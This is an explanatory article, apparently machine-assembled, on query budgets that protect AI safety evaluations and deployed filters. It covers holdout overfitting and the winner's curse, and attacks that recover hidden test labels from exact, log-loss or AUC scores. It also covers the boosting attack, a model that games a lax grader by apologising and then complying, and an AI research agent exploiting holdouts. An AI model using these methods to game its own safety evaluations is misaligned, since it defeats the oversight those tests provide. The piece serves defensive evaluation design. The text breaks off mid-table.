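# Limiting queries to safety evaluations as a defence against adaptive attacks

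## What a query budget protects

A query budget limits how often someone may submit to a safety evaluation or a safeguard, how much they learn from each answer, or both. A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does things it should not, such as helping a user build a weapon. A safeguard is a protection added to a model already in use, such as a filter that blocks such requests. Anyone who can submit repeatedly and see each answer can learn to get the answer they want, even if the model becomes no safer. A budget slows or stops that learning.

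The worry about repeatedly using the same test is older than AI safety. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, traces it to a 1973 book on pattern recognition, which warned that a long series of refinements guided by one test amounts to "training on the testing data". A later textbook advises researchers to keep the test data in a "vault" until the end of the work. Few follow this advice, and popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

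A developer might have to show an outside evaluator that a chat model misbehaves on no more than 5 per cent of a certain kind of request. The evaluator cannot try every such request, so it draws 1,000 of them at random. These prompts are the *holdout*, a set of test items that the developer never sees and that the evaluator uses only to score submissions. The developer submits a model, the model responds to all 1,000 prompts, and a *grader* (a rule, a program, another AI model or a person) marks each response as acceptable or not. The developer gets back only the percentage marked unacceptable, say 6.2 per cent.

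That exchange is one *query*, and the developer is the *querier*. If the developer retrains the model because of the 6.2 and submits it again, the new query is *adaptive*, meaning that the querier chose it based on earlier answers. If the developer had submitted both models before receiving any score, neither query would be adaptive. The score matters only as an estimate of the true rate, the share of all requests of this kind on which the model would misbehave.

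### Three harms and four queriers

After repeated queries, the score can stop reflecting how the model behaves on new prompts. The developer has then overfitted the holdout, meaning the model does better on these 1,000 prompts than it would on another 1,000 of the same kind, which testing on a fresh sample would reveal.

Testing a model on newly drawn prompts does not expose grader exploitation, in which the model earns its score through the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts any response that opens with an apology, a model that apologises and then complies with a harmful request will score equally well on old and new prompts marked by that grader. The literature does not always separate this from overfitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, for example, also applies "overfit" to models that exploit artifacts of the data. Whoever sets a query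 budget has to distinguish the two, because a larger holdout reduces overfitting but does not fix a faulty grader.

The remaining harm concerns systems already in use. An attacker looks for an input that gets through, such as a wording of a forbidden request that the filter fails to block. Each query submits a prompt rather than a model, there is no holdout, and the answer is the filter's own verdict. A high average block rate gives little protection, because the attacker may need only one success. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and the attacker is allowed 10,000, about ten will succeed.

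The main risk with the developer in the example is that the score loses its meaning. This can happen without bad intent, because keeping the version that scores best is ordinary engineering. Hardt (2015) pointed out in *The reusable holdout* that a company is in the same position when it checks every improvement to a system on one internal benchmark. If the developer also trains the model on the grader's verdicts, grader exploitation becomes a risk.

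A contestant in a machine learning competition submits to a public leaderboard and sees how their rank changes. The chief danger is again overfitting. As Hardt describes it, teams pursue changes that raised their score and abandon those that lowered it, until the public score rises but true performance does not. An AI research agent, a model that devises and tests changes to other models by itself, threatens both the holdout and the grader, and can submit around the clock. An outsider who probes a deployed safeguard is looking for an input that gets through.

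### What one score is worth

Begin with a developer who submits a single model and finished it before anyone scored it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, limits how far the score is likely to fall from the true rate. For a holdout of n prompts and any margin ε,

P(|score − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043, so with at least 95 per cent probability over the draw of the prompts, the score lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, the estimate can be as accurate as one likes if the held-out set is large enough. Quadrupling the set halves the margin. Because the inequality holds for any true rate, its margin is wide when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives a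 margin of only about 1.4 points.

Suppose the developer finishes several models and reports only the best score. Each score on its own is a fair estimate, but the best one tends to overstate the model's safety because the developer picked it for being good, and part of what made it good was luck with the prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For equally safe models whose scores have independent errors, the expected overstatement is the standard error of one score times a multiplier that depends on the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen; for ten it is 1.54.

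If ten models each respond safely to 70 per cent of such requests and are tested on 200 items, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 5 points, above the true rate. The winner will therefore score 75 per cent on average, though it is no safer than the other nine. When misbehaviour is rare, the gain is smaller in points but can matter more. If ten models each have a true misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent, the winner's measured rate will typically be less than 3 per cent on the same 200 items and about 4 per cent on the full 1,000 prompts.

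Simulations and real leaderboards both show the effect. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems of identical quality on 500 items, with more versions tried for one than for the other. Reporting the best score inflated the result by 1.5 points after 3 tries and by 4.0 points after 50, so a comparison of the two systems partly measured how many versions of each had been tried. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the winner's curse made top scores on 14 public benchmarks between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the overstatement was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

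Outsiders often can't see the losing tries. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, some companies could test variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine Meta's testing of 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so picking the best of them raises the score less than picking the best of 27 independent tries would. Yang and Chen estimate that the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. The multiplier above is therefore too high for similar variants.

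### Many models fixed in advance

An evaluator who knows how many models are coming can widen the margin to cover them all. The chance that at least one of k scores is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, and combined with Hoeffding's inequality it gives

P(at least one of k scores is off by ε or more) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 prompts and the same 95 per cent assurance, the margin grows from 4.3 points for one model to 5.5 for ten, 6.4 for a hundred and 7.3 for a thousand. It holds for all k scores at once, including the best. The margin grows slowly because it depends on k only through its logarithm, provided the queries are fixed in advance. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues did the calculation for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images. If 257,397 models, each with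 a true accuracy of 75.6 per cent, were fixed beforehand, every score would lie within one point of the true accuracy with 95 per cent probability. They used exact binomial probabilities; Hoeffding's cruder inequality would allow only about 550 models. Either number would be a generous budget for a safety evaluation, if developers really did fix their models beforehand.

### Why the guarantee fails when scores guide the next model

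Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the draw of prompts. If the model was finished before the prompts were drawn, lucky and unlucky prompts mostly cancel out. But once the developer has seen a score and kept the changes that improved it, some of those changes will have helped only because they happened to suit these particular prompts. The model then depends on the draw, and the luck no longer cancels out.

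The union bound does not solve this problem. It covers a list of k models fixed in advance, but a developer who reacts to scores has no such list, because the tenth model depends on the first nine scores. To be safe, the evaluator would have to cover every model the developer might have built after any possible sequence of scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of such possibilities can grow exponentially.

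A single adaptive query can produce a misleadingly high score. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from a set of yes-or-no features. The label and features are all coin flips, so no rule can be expected to be right more than half the time on new records. The analyst first asks how often each feature agrees with the label in the data, then builds a rule that takes a majority vote among the features that agreed more than 50 per cent of the time, and asks for its score. These features agreed with the label by chance, and the vote combines their chance agreements. With 1,000 records, the final rule appears to be right 55 per cent of the time with 100 queries and 67 per cent with 1,000 queries, even though only the last query depended on earlier answers. A developer who tries a hundred useless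 changes one by one, then combines those that seemed to help, does much the same thing.

When the evaluator returns exact scores, the error for k queries fixed in advance grows as √(log k / n), while for adaptive queries it can grow as √(k / n). The second rate describes an unusually bad case. Mania and colleagues point to replication studies in which popular benchmarks held up well after years of reuse. Small holdouts fare worse. In experiments by Hu and Tang, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

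An evaluator could avoid this problem entirely by using fresh prompts for every query, which Smith calls data splitting, but each score would be less precise. If ten queries split 1,000 prompts, each gets 100, and the margin of error that covers all ten scores rises from 5.5 points to 17. This loss of precision explains the interest in reusing a holdout under a query budget.

### Total limits, rate limits and limits on the answer

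A total limit caps the number of queries ever allowed against a holdout. A rate limit caps the number in a given period, such as a day, and allows more when the next period begins. *Challenge Phases Setup*, a guide for the competition platform EvalAI, describes separate settings for submissions per day, per month and in total. In its sample configuration, one test phase allows 5 submissions a day, 50 a month and 50 in total, and stays open from 2019 to 2099. Without the total limit, a team could submit about 48,000 times under the monthly limit.

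The risk of overfitting depends on the total number of queries. Waiting between queries does not restore a holdout, because a developer who submits again a month later still remembers the earlier scores. A limit on the total also gives the querier fewer chances to come across a mistake in the grader, though a querier who finds one can benefit from it on every remaining query.

A total limit on queries is seldom practical against outsiders, because a company can hardly cut off its customers permanently, but it can limit how fast they send queries. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, states that rate limits delay attacks but do not prevent them. At one try a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 tries takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week. How much that delay helps depends on whether anyone notices the attack in that time. The guide also recommends an overall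 cap across all users, because an attacker may use several accounts at once.

Neither kind of limit restricts what the querier learns from a single answer. The evaluator in the example could reveal less by returning "pass" or "fail" instead of 6.2 per cent. EvalAI lets organisers choose how many decimal places a leaderboard shows and whether contestants see their scores at all. OWASP advises companies to round or hide the confidence values that a model attaches to its outputs, because attackers use them to tell whether they are getting closer. Smith describes an extreme case in which an evaluator reports averages to unlimited precision. A querier can then design one query whose answer encodes the entire holdout in its last digits, and a second that scores perfectly on the holdout and close to zero on new data.

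## Count what each answer gives away

An evaluator who reuses a holdout can count the sequences of answers a developer might receive, even without being able to list every model the developer might build. If each query returns only "pass" or "fail", the number of possible sequences doubles with each query and reaches 2²⁰, or about a million, after twenty. If the developer has no other access to the holdout, the next model can depend on its particular prompts only through these answers. The twenty-first model is therefore one of about a million candidates, and the margin of error depends on that number only through its logarithm.

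### From bits to a margin of error

The *transcript* is the full record of answers a querier has received. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b cases, an answer with v possible values counts as log₂ v bits.

To derive the margin, imagine that before the first query the developer writes down how they would react to every possible answer, including the result of any coin they might flip. Each transcript then leads to exactly one final model, and transcripts of b bits lead to at most 2^b final models. None of these models depends on the draw of prompts. The model that the developer would build after "fail, fail, pass" is the same whichever prompts the evaluator draws; the draw only decides which model on the list the developer ends up submitting. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each model on the list, and the union bound gives

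P(final score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2^b × 2 exp(−2nε²).

If the evaluator accepts a probability δ of a larger error, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

When b = 0, this is the margin for a single model fixed in advance. Each additional bit doubles the list and adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator. Real developers don't write such a plan, but the argument holds as long as they learn nothing about the holdout except the answers.

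Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved a more general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If a bad outcome has probability at most β for every fixed transcript, its probability is at most 2^b × β when the querier acts on b bits of answers. The result holds wherever the data come from and whatever the querier does with the answers, so it covers a developer who is trying to cheat as well as one who is only careless.

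The same reasoning also protects the intermediate scores. In a proof for competition leaderboards, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) arranges the possible models as a tree. The first model is the root, and each possible answer leads to the next model. With pass-or-fail answers, a tree of 21 models in sequence has 2²¹ − 1 nodes, about twice as many as its last level. Covering all 21 scores instead of just the last therefore takes about one more bit.

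### Twenty answers on 1,000 prompts

If the evaluator has 1,000 prompts, accepts a 5 per cent risk and has already given the developer 20 pass-or-fail answers, b is 20 and the margin is √((13.9 + 3.7) / 2,000), or 9.4 points. A score in whole percentage points can take 101 values, which is 6.7 bits per answer and 133 bits for all 20. An exact score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits per answer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) counts exact scores in the same way, with k scores on n prompts allowing at most (n + 1)^k transcripts.

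| What the developer sees after each query | Bits in 20 answers (1,000 prompts) | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Margin with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Pass or fail | 20 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Score in whole per cent | 133 | 21.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Exact score | 199 | 26.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Exact score on a fresh twentieth of the prompts | not needed | 25.9 points | 8.2 points |

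The last row shows data splitting, where each of 20 models is tested on 50 (or 500) prompts that no earlier model was tested on. Its margin covers all 20 scores at once. With exact scores, reusing the holdout gives no better guarantee than splitting it. An evaluator who wants a worst-case guarantee from reuse must reveal less in each answer, and rounding exact scores to whole percentages helps much less than replacing whole percentages with pass or fail.

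The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many bits an evaluator can reveal for a given error. If the evaluator can tolerate an error of 10 points on 1,000 prompts, the limit is 23 bits. That is enough for 23 pass-or-fail answers, three scores in whole per cent or two exact scores. With 10,000 prompts the limit is 283 bits, enough for 283 pass-or-fail answers, 42 scores in whole per cent or 21 exact scores. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the size of the holdout.

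Everything the developer learns about the holdout counts towards the total. If the evaluator divides the 1,000 prompts into ten categories of 100 and reports an exact score for each, one report reveals 67 bits. After 20 such reports the margin is 68 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Answers given to other people also count if the developer can see them. Ten developers who each receive 20 pass-or-fail answers and publish them reveal 200 bits in total, as much as one developer who receives 20 exact scores.

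The margin is an upper bound on the error and a poor guide to its likely size. It is especially conservative for exact scores because it counts all 1,001 values as equally useful to the developer, even though most models score within a narrow range. It does not cover grader exploitation.

### Reading a label by changing one answer

Exact scores can reveal a test's hidden answers. Suppose a developer's filter must sort 1,000 prompts into harmful and harmless, and the evaluator returns the exact percentage sorted correctly. The developer submits one list of answers, then submits it again with a single answer reversed. The score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is correct and falls by 0.1 if it is wrong, so the developer learns that prompt's label either way. Repeating this for every prompt takes 1,001 queries in total and reveals all the labels needed for a perfect score, without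 making the filter any better at recognising harm.

The same trick works with pass-or-fail results once a submission scores exactly the pass mark. If reversing one answer makes the submission fail, the original answer was correct. If it still passes, the reversed answer is correct. Each query then reveals one label, which is the most a one-bit result can reveal.

A developer who submits a chat model and never sees the holdout prompts can still test whether a particular prompt is among them. They make the model misbehave on that prompt and behave as before on everything else. If the exact score worsens by 0.1 points, the prompt is in the holdout.

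An attacker who sees exact scores can recover the labels faster than by changing one answer at a time. The problem resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player proposes a whole sequence and learns only how many positions are right. For n yes-or-no labels, Feldman and colleagues cite a 1963 result that the best strategy needs a number of queries proportional to n / log n, and a later algorithm that achieves this efficiently. The number cannot be much lower because each exact score holds so few bits. With 1,000 labels, the labels hold 1,000 bits and a score holds about 10, so no method can guarantee full recovery in fewer than 101 queries.

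### Scores with many decimals

The percentage of correct answers on 1,000 prompts has only 1,001 possible values. Other common scores have far more, so a single score can reveal many labels. In Smith's extreme case, an analyst encodes the whole holdout in the last digits of one average.

One such score is the AUC, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the submission rates the harmful one as more dangerous. Suppose a submission ranks four prompts from least to most dangerous and receives an AUC of 0.75. There must then be two harmful and two harmless prompts, which make four pairs, with three in the right order. This is possible only if the second and fourth prompts are the harmful ones. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) likewise gives a case in which one AUC score determines every label. On larger test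 sets the leak is usually partial. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes how a contestant whose guesses are already accurate can deduce a few labels for certain, and how other contestants can use the score to improve their guesses.

Log-loss gives away more. A submission states a probability for each label, and its log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) showed that one log-loss score of unlimited precision reveals every label in a test set of any size. The method relies on each whole number having only one prime factorisation.

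The querier assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to five yes-or-no items. For an item with prime q, the submission gives "yes" the probability q/(q + 1) and "no" the probability 1/(q + 1), so the five "yes" probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. The product of the probabilities given to the correct labels is a fraction whose denominator, before simplifying, is always 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. Its numerator is the product of the primes whose items are "yes". If the evaluator returns a log-loss of (1/5) ln(2,304/55), or about 0.747, the querier undoes the averaging and the logarithm to recover the fraction 55/2,304, then multiplies it by 6,912 to get 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth items are "yes" and the other two are "no".

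Real scores have limited precision, so one answer can reveal only so many labels. A 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values, so it can reveal at most 64 yes-or-no labels. A querier can get round this limit by extracting one batch of labels per query. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, did this in a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Contestants sorted cervical cancer screening images into three categories. In the first stage, they could submit five times a day, and each time Kaggle returned the log-loss on all 512 test images.

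Whitehill deduced the image labels from the contest's scores, without training a model. For most of the attack, each submission assigned six chosen images probabilities spaced so that each of the 729 possible combinations of their labels would produce a recognisably different score. Images already solved received their known labels, and the rest received a probability of one third for every category, which added a known amount to the loss. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants. For the final ranking, Kaggle added images it had not used to score earlier submissions, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

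The 512 three-way labels hold 812 bits, so the attack extracted about 8 bits per answer. With pass-or-fail answers, the attack would have needed at least 812 queries, or more than five months at five a day. Whitehill also derived a version that works when the score covers a fixed but unknown part of the test set, so hiding which items count would not have prevented the attack.

Adding a limited error to the score does not always protect the labels either. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that a single query can still reveal every label if the querier knows the maximum error and can submit numbers of unlimited precision. Log-loss makes this possible because it penalises confident mistakes without limit. The querier can submit extreme probabilities that push the scores for different labellings too far apart for the added error to obscure the difference. The attack is impractical on a large test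 set because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of labels. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions*, a second paper by the same team (2021), extends single-query attacks to a broad class of other loss functions.

An evaluator can remove much of this danger by choosing a score with few possible values. Even setting a minimum for the submitted probabilities helps. Kaggle did not accept values below about 10⁻¹⁵, and Whitehill proved that such a minimum limits how far apart the possible scores can be. That distance shrinks exponentially with the number of labels in a batch, and in practice Whitehill could not find suitable probabilities for seven images at once.

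### The boosting attack

A querier can also inflate an ordinary percentage score without working out any label for certain. Blum and Hardt describe a *boosting attack*, which combines many weak guesses into a stronger one. The querier submits k lists of random yes-or-no labels and keeps those that score at least 50 per cent. The final submission gives each item the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

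The gain follows from three small calculations. Take n = 4,000 items and k = 400 random submissions.

1. A random list is right on half the items on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.79 points. The lists that score above half beat it by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4/√n. That makes them right 50.63 per cent of the time.
2. About half the lists, k/2 = 200, survive. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes is 101.26 out of 200, a lead of 1.26 over an even split. The standard deviation of the vote is √200 / 2 = 7.07, so the lead is 0.18 standard deviations.
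3. Near the middle of a bell curve, a lead of 0.18 standard deviations raises the chance of a correct majority by 0.18 × 0.4, or about 7 points.

The final submission therefore scores about 57 per cent on the holdout and 50 per cent on new data. For k queries and n records, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.225 × √(k/n), as long as k is well below n, so four times as many queries double the gain. The 57 per cent is close to the 55 per cent that Smith reports for a majority vote with the same ratio of queries to records.

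Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the public score. The evaluator rounded scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did. The public score of the combined submission became strongly biased as the number of submissions grew, but the same submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Their Ladder leaderboard, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, stayed accurate to within ordinary chance variation.

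The attack wastes some of the information in the scores. A list that scores 48 per cent is useful too, because its answers are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Feldman and colleagues use every list and give more weight to those whose scores lie further from chance. With 400 queries on 4,000 items, this raises the gain from about 7 points to about 12. On the evaluator's 1,000 prompts, combining 20 random submissions in this way would gain 5 to 6 points. The guarantee for 20 exact scores allows for an error of 27 points, so an evaluator who relies on it is preparing for a much larger error than this attack would cause.

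A developer can submit all the random lists in these attacks together, before seeing any score. Such a batch is one *round of adaptivity*, and the final submission is a second. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that, with suitably rounded averages, the worst-case error already grows as √(k/n) in the second round, and further rounds do not make that rate worse. Requiring large batches therefore protects little if developers may submit once more after seeing the scores. Splitting the holdout between the rounds does help. If 500 prompts are used to score the first batch and another 500 to score the final model, the margin on the final model is 6.1 points, however the developer used the earlier scores.

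### More possible answers per item

The boosting attack is weaker when each item has more than two possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test. Feldman and colleagues proved that if the querier starts with no knowledge of the answers, the number of queries needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of options, m. They could not show that any attack achieved this rate when queries were few. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found an efficient attack that achieves it, apart from logarithmic factors. With a modest number of queries, the attack's expected gain is at least (1/8) × √(k/(mn)).

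In their single-query attack, the querier answers "A" to every question. If the score is at least 1/m, the final submission also answers "A" throughout; otherwise it answers "B" throughout. When the correct answers are random, "A" is usually correct slightly more or less often than 1/m of the time, and the querier gains by knowing which. With more queries, the attack divides the test into groups of questions and does something similar in each.

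An attacker's prior knowledge removes some of the protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, using a model that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Their best attack considered only the categories the model rated most likely for each image, and it overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. The same ratio of queries to items gives about 12 points on random binary labels, so the remaining uncertainty still made the attack harder, even with a good model. For a safety evaluation with four options per question, the protection depends on how many options a competent model cannot rule out.

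### When rounding helps

The boosting attack uses only whether each random list scored above or below 50 per cent. On a test of n items, chance moves these scores by about 1/(2√n) in either direction, so rounding hides little unless the steps are larger than that. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack's gain from k queries is still proportional to √(k/n) if every answer is within 1/√n (1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items) of the exact score. Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which is finer than 1/√n for any test set of up to ten billion items.

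For 1,000 prompts, 1/√n is 3.2 points. Reporting whole percentages therefore barely hinders this attack, although it removes a third of the bits from the transcript. The threshold is lower when misbehaviour is rare, because the score then varies less by chance. At a true rate of 5 per cent, it is about 1.4 points.

Rounding to the nearest 10 points interferes with random submissions. On 1,000 prompts, fewer than one in 500 would receive any answer other than "50 per cent", and the querier would learn almost nothing from those that received it. But a querier who already has a filter that scores close to 55 per cent can make small random changes to it. These tip the rounded score between 50 and 60, so each answer again shows whether the changes helped. A pass mark creates the same opportunity for any submission that scores close to it.

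An evaluator therefore cannot judge a rounding rule only by its effect on random guesses. Counting bits still works when the querier searches for the rounding boundaries. For example, scores rounded to the nearest 10 points have 11 possible values, and 20 such scores on 1,000 prompts leave a margin of 16 points.

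## Answer less, and less often

Twenty pass-or-fail answers amount to 20 bits only if every sequence of passes and fails can occur. If the evaluator stops answering after the first pass, only 21 sequences are possible: the first pass comes on one of the twenty tries, or all twenty fail. These amount to 4.4 bits, so the same holdout supports a much stronger guarantee without the evaluator adding noise to any answer. Reporting a score only when it clearly improves, or scoring many models in one batch, similarly reduces the information revealed.

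### A gate that closes at the first pass

Dwork and colleagues call the general form of this rule SparseValidate. The querier may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a model fails on at most 10 prompts, and the evaluator answers truthfully. The evaluator sets two limits beforehand, m on the total number of queries and B on the number of "yes" answers, and stops answering when either is reached. A question that combines several conditions, for example at most 10 failures overall and none on prompts about biological weapons, counts as one query.

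Suppose that a query fixed before the prompts are drawn has a probability of at most β of getting a wrong "yes". For an adaptive querier, the probability is at most m^B × β because, by the same transcript count as before, answers with so few "yes"es can lead to at most m^B different queries.

For a gate that closes at the first pass, B is 1 and the factor is only m. A developer still submitting on the fifteenth try must have received fourteen fails. They could have predicted those results and planned the fifteenth model before the first query. Twenty adaptive tries therefore carry no more risk than twenty models fixed in advance.

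Suppose that an evaluator with 1,000 prompts passes any model that fails on at most 10 of them, and that a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent is unsafe. Such a model fails on 20 prompts on average but, by the binomial distribution, has a 1.02 per cent chance of failing on 10 or fewer and passing by luck. Over 20 tries, the chance of a false pass is at most 20.5 per cent, however the developer responds to failed tries. If the tries used 20 unsafe models that failed on unrelated prompts, the chance would be 18.6 per cent, close to that limit. If the evaluator instead allows at most 6 failures, the chance drops to 0.023 per cent per try and at most 0.46 per cent over all 20. Allowing 7 would raise the 20-try limit to 1.4 per cent.

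The stricter mark also stops some safe models. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent passes a mark of 10 almost 99 per cent of the time, but a mark of 6 only 76 per cent of the time. The cost rises quickly if the gate stays open after a pass:

| Passes before the gate closes | Possible models to cover in 20 tries | Highest mark that keeps the risk of a false pass under 1% | Chance that a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
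|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 failures | 76% |
| 2 | 210 | 4 failures | 44% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 3 failures | 26% |
| No limit | 1,048,575 | 0 failures | 0.7% |

A larger holdout removes most of this drawback. With 2,000 prompts and a pass mark of 20 failures, a gate that closes after the first pass keeps the risk of a false pass over 20 tries below 0.7 per cent, and the safe model passes more than 99 per cent of the time.

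The argument fails if the developer learns anything besides "fail". Suppose the evaluator lists the 20 prompts on which the first model failed. The developer can make the model refuse those 20 and change nothing else, and it will pass with no failures while still failing on 2 per cent of new prompts. Returning only the number of failures is less damaging, but it still lets the developer see which changes helped. If the grader stops at the eleventh failure, the time it takes to answer can also reveal information, so the evaluator should always run the whole holdout. Once a model has passed and the gate has closed permanently, the evaluator can safely publish everything, including the prompts.

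*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a working system that uses this rule. It automatically tests every new version of a model and returns a pass or a fail. In one mode, the developer sees every result. In another, the results go to an email address the developer cannot read, so no query is adaptive. A third mode, "firstChange", shows results until they first change, and then requires a new test set.

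One example from Renggli and colleagues requires an accuracy above 80 per cent, with a tolerance of 5 points and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error. If the developer sees all 32 results, the system needs 6,279 labelled examples. If the gate closes at the first pass, the factor 2³² in the calculation becomes 32, and about 2,540 examples are enough. A fresh test set for each version would require about 81,000 in total. At a tolerance of 1 point, the system needs 156,955 examples if it shows every result and about 63,400 if the gate closes at the first pass. Renggli and colleagues found that many users considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 evaluations reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day if each label takes two seconds.

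### When the developer keeps releasing updates

An evaluator that stops answering after the first pass suits a developer who needs one approval, but not a medical device maker who improves its software every few months and needs each version approved. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by a team from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration, studies that case. In the paper, the evaluator reveals only whether it approved each update.

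The simple correction divides the permitted error equally among all the models the developer might submit. With 20 updates and a total allowance of 5 per cent, each of about a million possible models is allowed an error probability of about one in 20 million, and almost no update can pass a test that strict. Most of the allowance goes to models that would be submitted only after sequences of answers that will never occur.

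Feng and colleagues let the developer say beforehand which sequences are likely and give those a larger share of the error allowance. When the evaluator approves an update, its share passes to later updates. This is safe because a correct approval uses none of the allowance, and after a wrong one, the error that the allowance covers has already happened. A developer who expects every update to pass can put the whole allowance on the sequence in which all of them do. The evaluator then tests each update at the full 5 per cent until one fails, and the chance of approving any bad update in the series is still at most 5 per cent. The first failure uses up the allowance, and the developer then needs new test data.

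Successive versions of a model usually resemble each other, and two further rules make use of this. One adjusts the tests within a run of rejected updates to account for how similar the updates are. Under the other, the developer describes a hypothetical series of updates in advance, and real updates that stay close to it get more lenient tests. In the team's experiments, these rules approved substantially more good updates than the plain correction while keeping wrong approvals within the limit.

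### The Ladder

A developer who receives only "fail" cannot tell whether the work is going in the right direction. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, gives some guidance by displaying a score that seldom changes. For a misbehaviour rate, where lower is better, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size η and displays the first model's rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
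2. For each later submission, the evaluator computes the exact rate on the holdout but does not reveal it.
3. If that rate is more than η below the displayed figure, the evaluator rounds it and displays it instead.
4. Otherwise the displayed figure stays as it was.

With a step of 1 point, a developer whose four models score 6.2, 5.6, 7.9 and 4.7 per cent sees 6, 6, 6 and 5. The second model was probably a little better than the first, and the third was worse, but the developer cannot tell the three apart. Small gains still count once they add up, because the evaluator compares each model with the displayed figure rather than with the previous submission.

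The guarantee covers only the best model so far. It assumes that researchers care only whether a model beats their previous best, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the leaderboard principle. The error to control is then the largest gap, at any point in the series, between the displayed figure and the true rate of the best model submitted by then. In a safety evaluation, the displayed figure may be 5 per cent while the newest model's own rate is 8 per cent. If the developer plans to release the newest model, the evaluator must either insist on the release of the model that produced the figure or test the newest one separately.

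The proof relies on how rarely the figure can change. Each change lowers it by at least η, and a rate cannot fall below zero, so there are at most about 1/η changes. To reconstruct the whole transcript, it is enough to know when each change happened and what the new figure was. That takes about (1/η) × log₂(k/η) bits for k queries, however many unchanged answers lie in between. Combining this count with Hoeffding's inequality gives

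P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1).

A large step makes the displayed figure coarse, but a small one lets it change more times, which reveals more. With k queries and a holdout of n prompts, the best compromise gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of queries appears only inside the logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance. Because of the cube root, however, halving the error takes about eight times as many prompts, ignoring the logarithm, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

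The explicit bound shows how large a holdout must be before the Ladder helps. The table compares the Ladder's margins with those from the transcript count, at 95 per cent confidence and with the most favourable step size in each case.

| Queries | Ladder, 1,000 prompts | Ladder, 100,000 prompts | Exact scores, 100,000 prompts | Pass or fail, 100,000 prompts |
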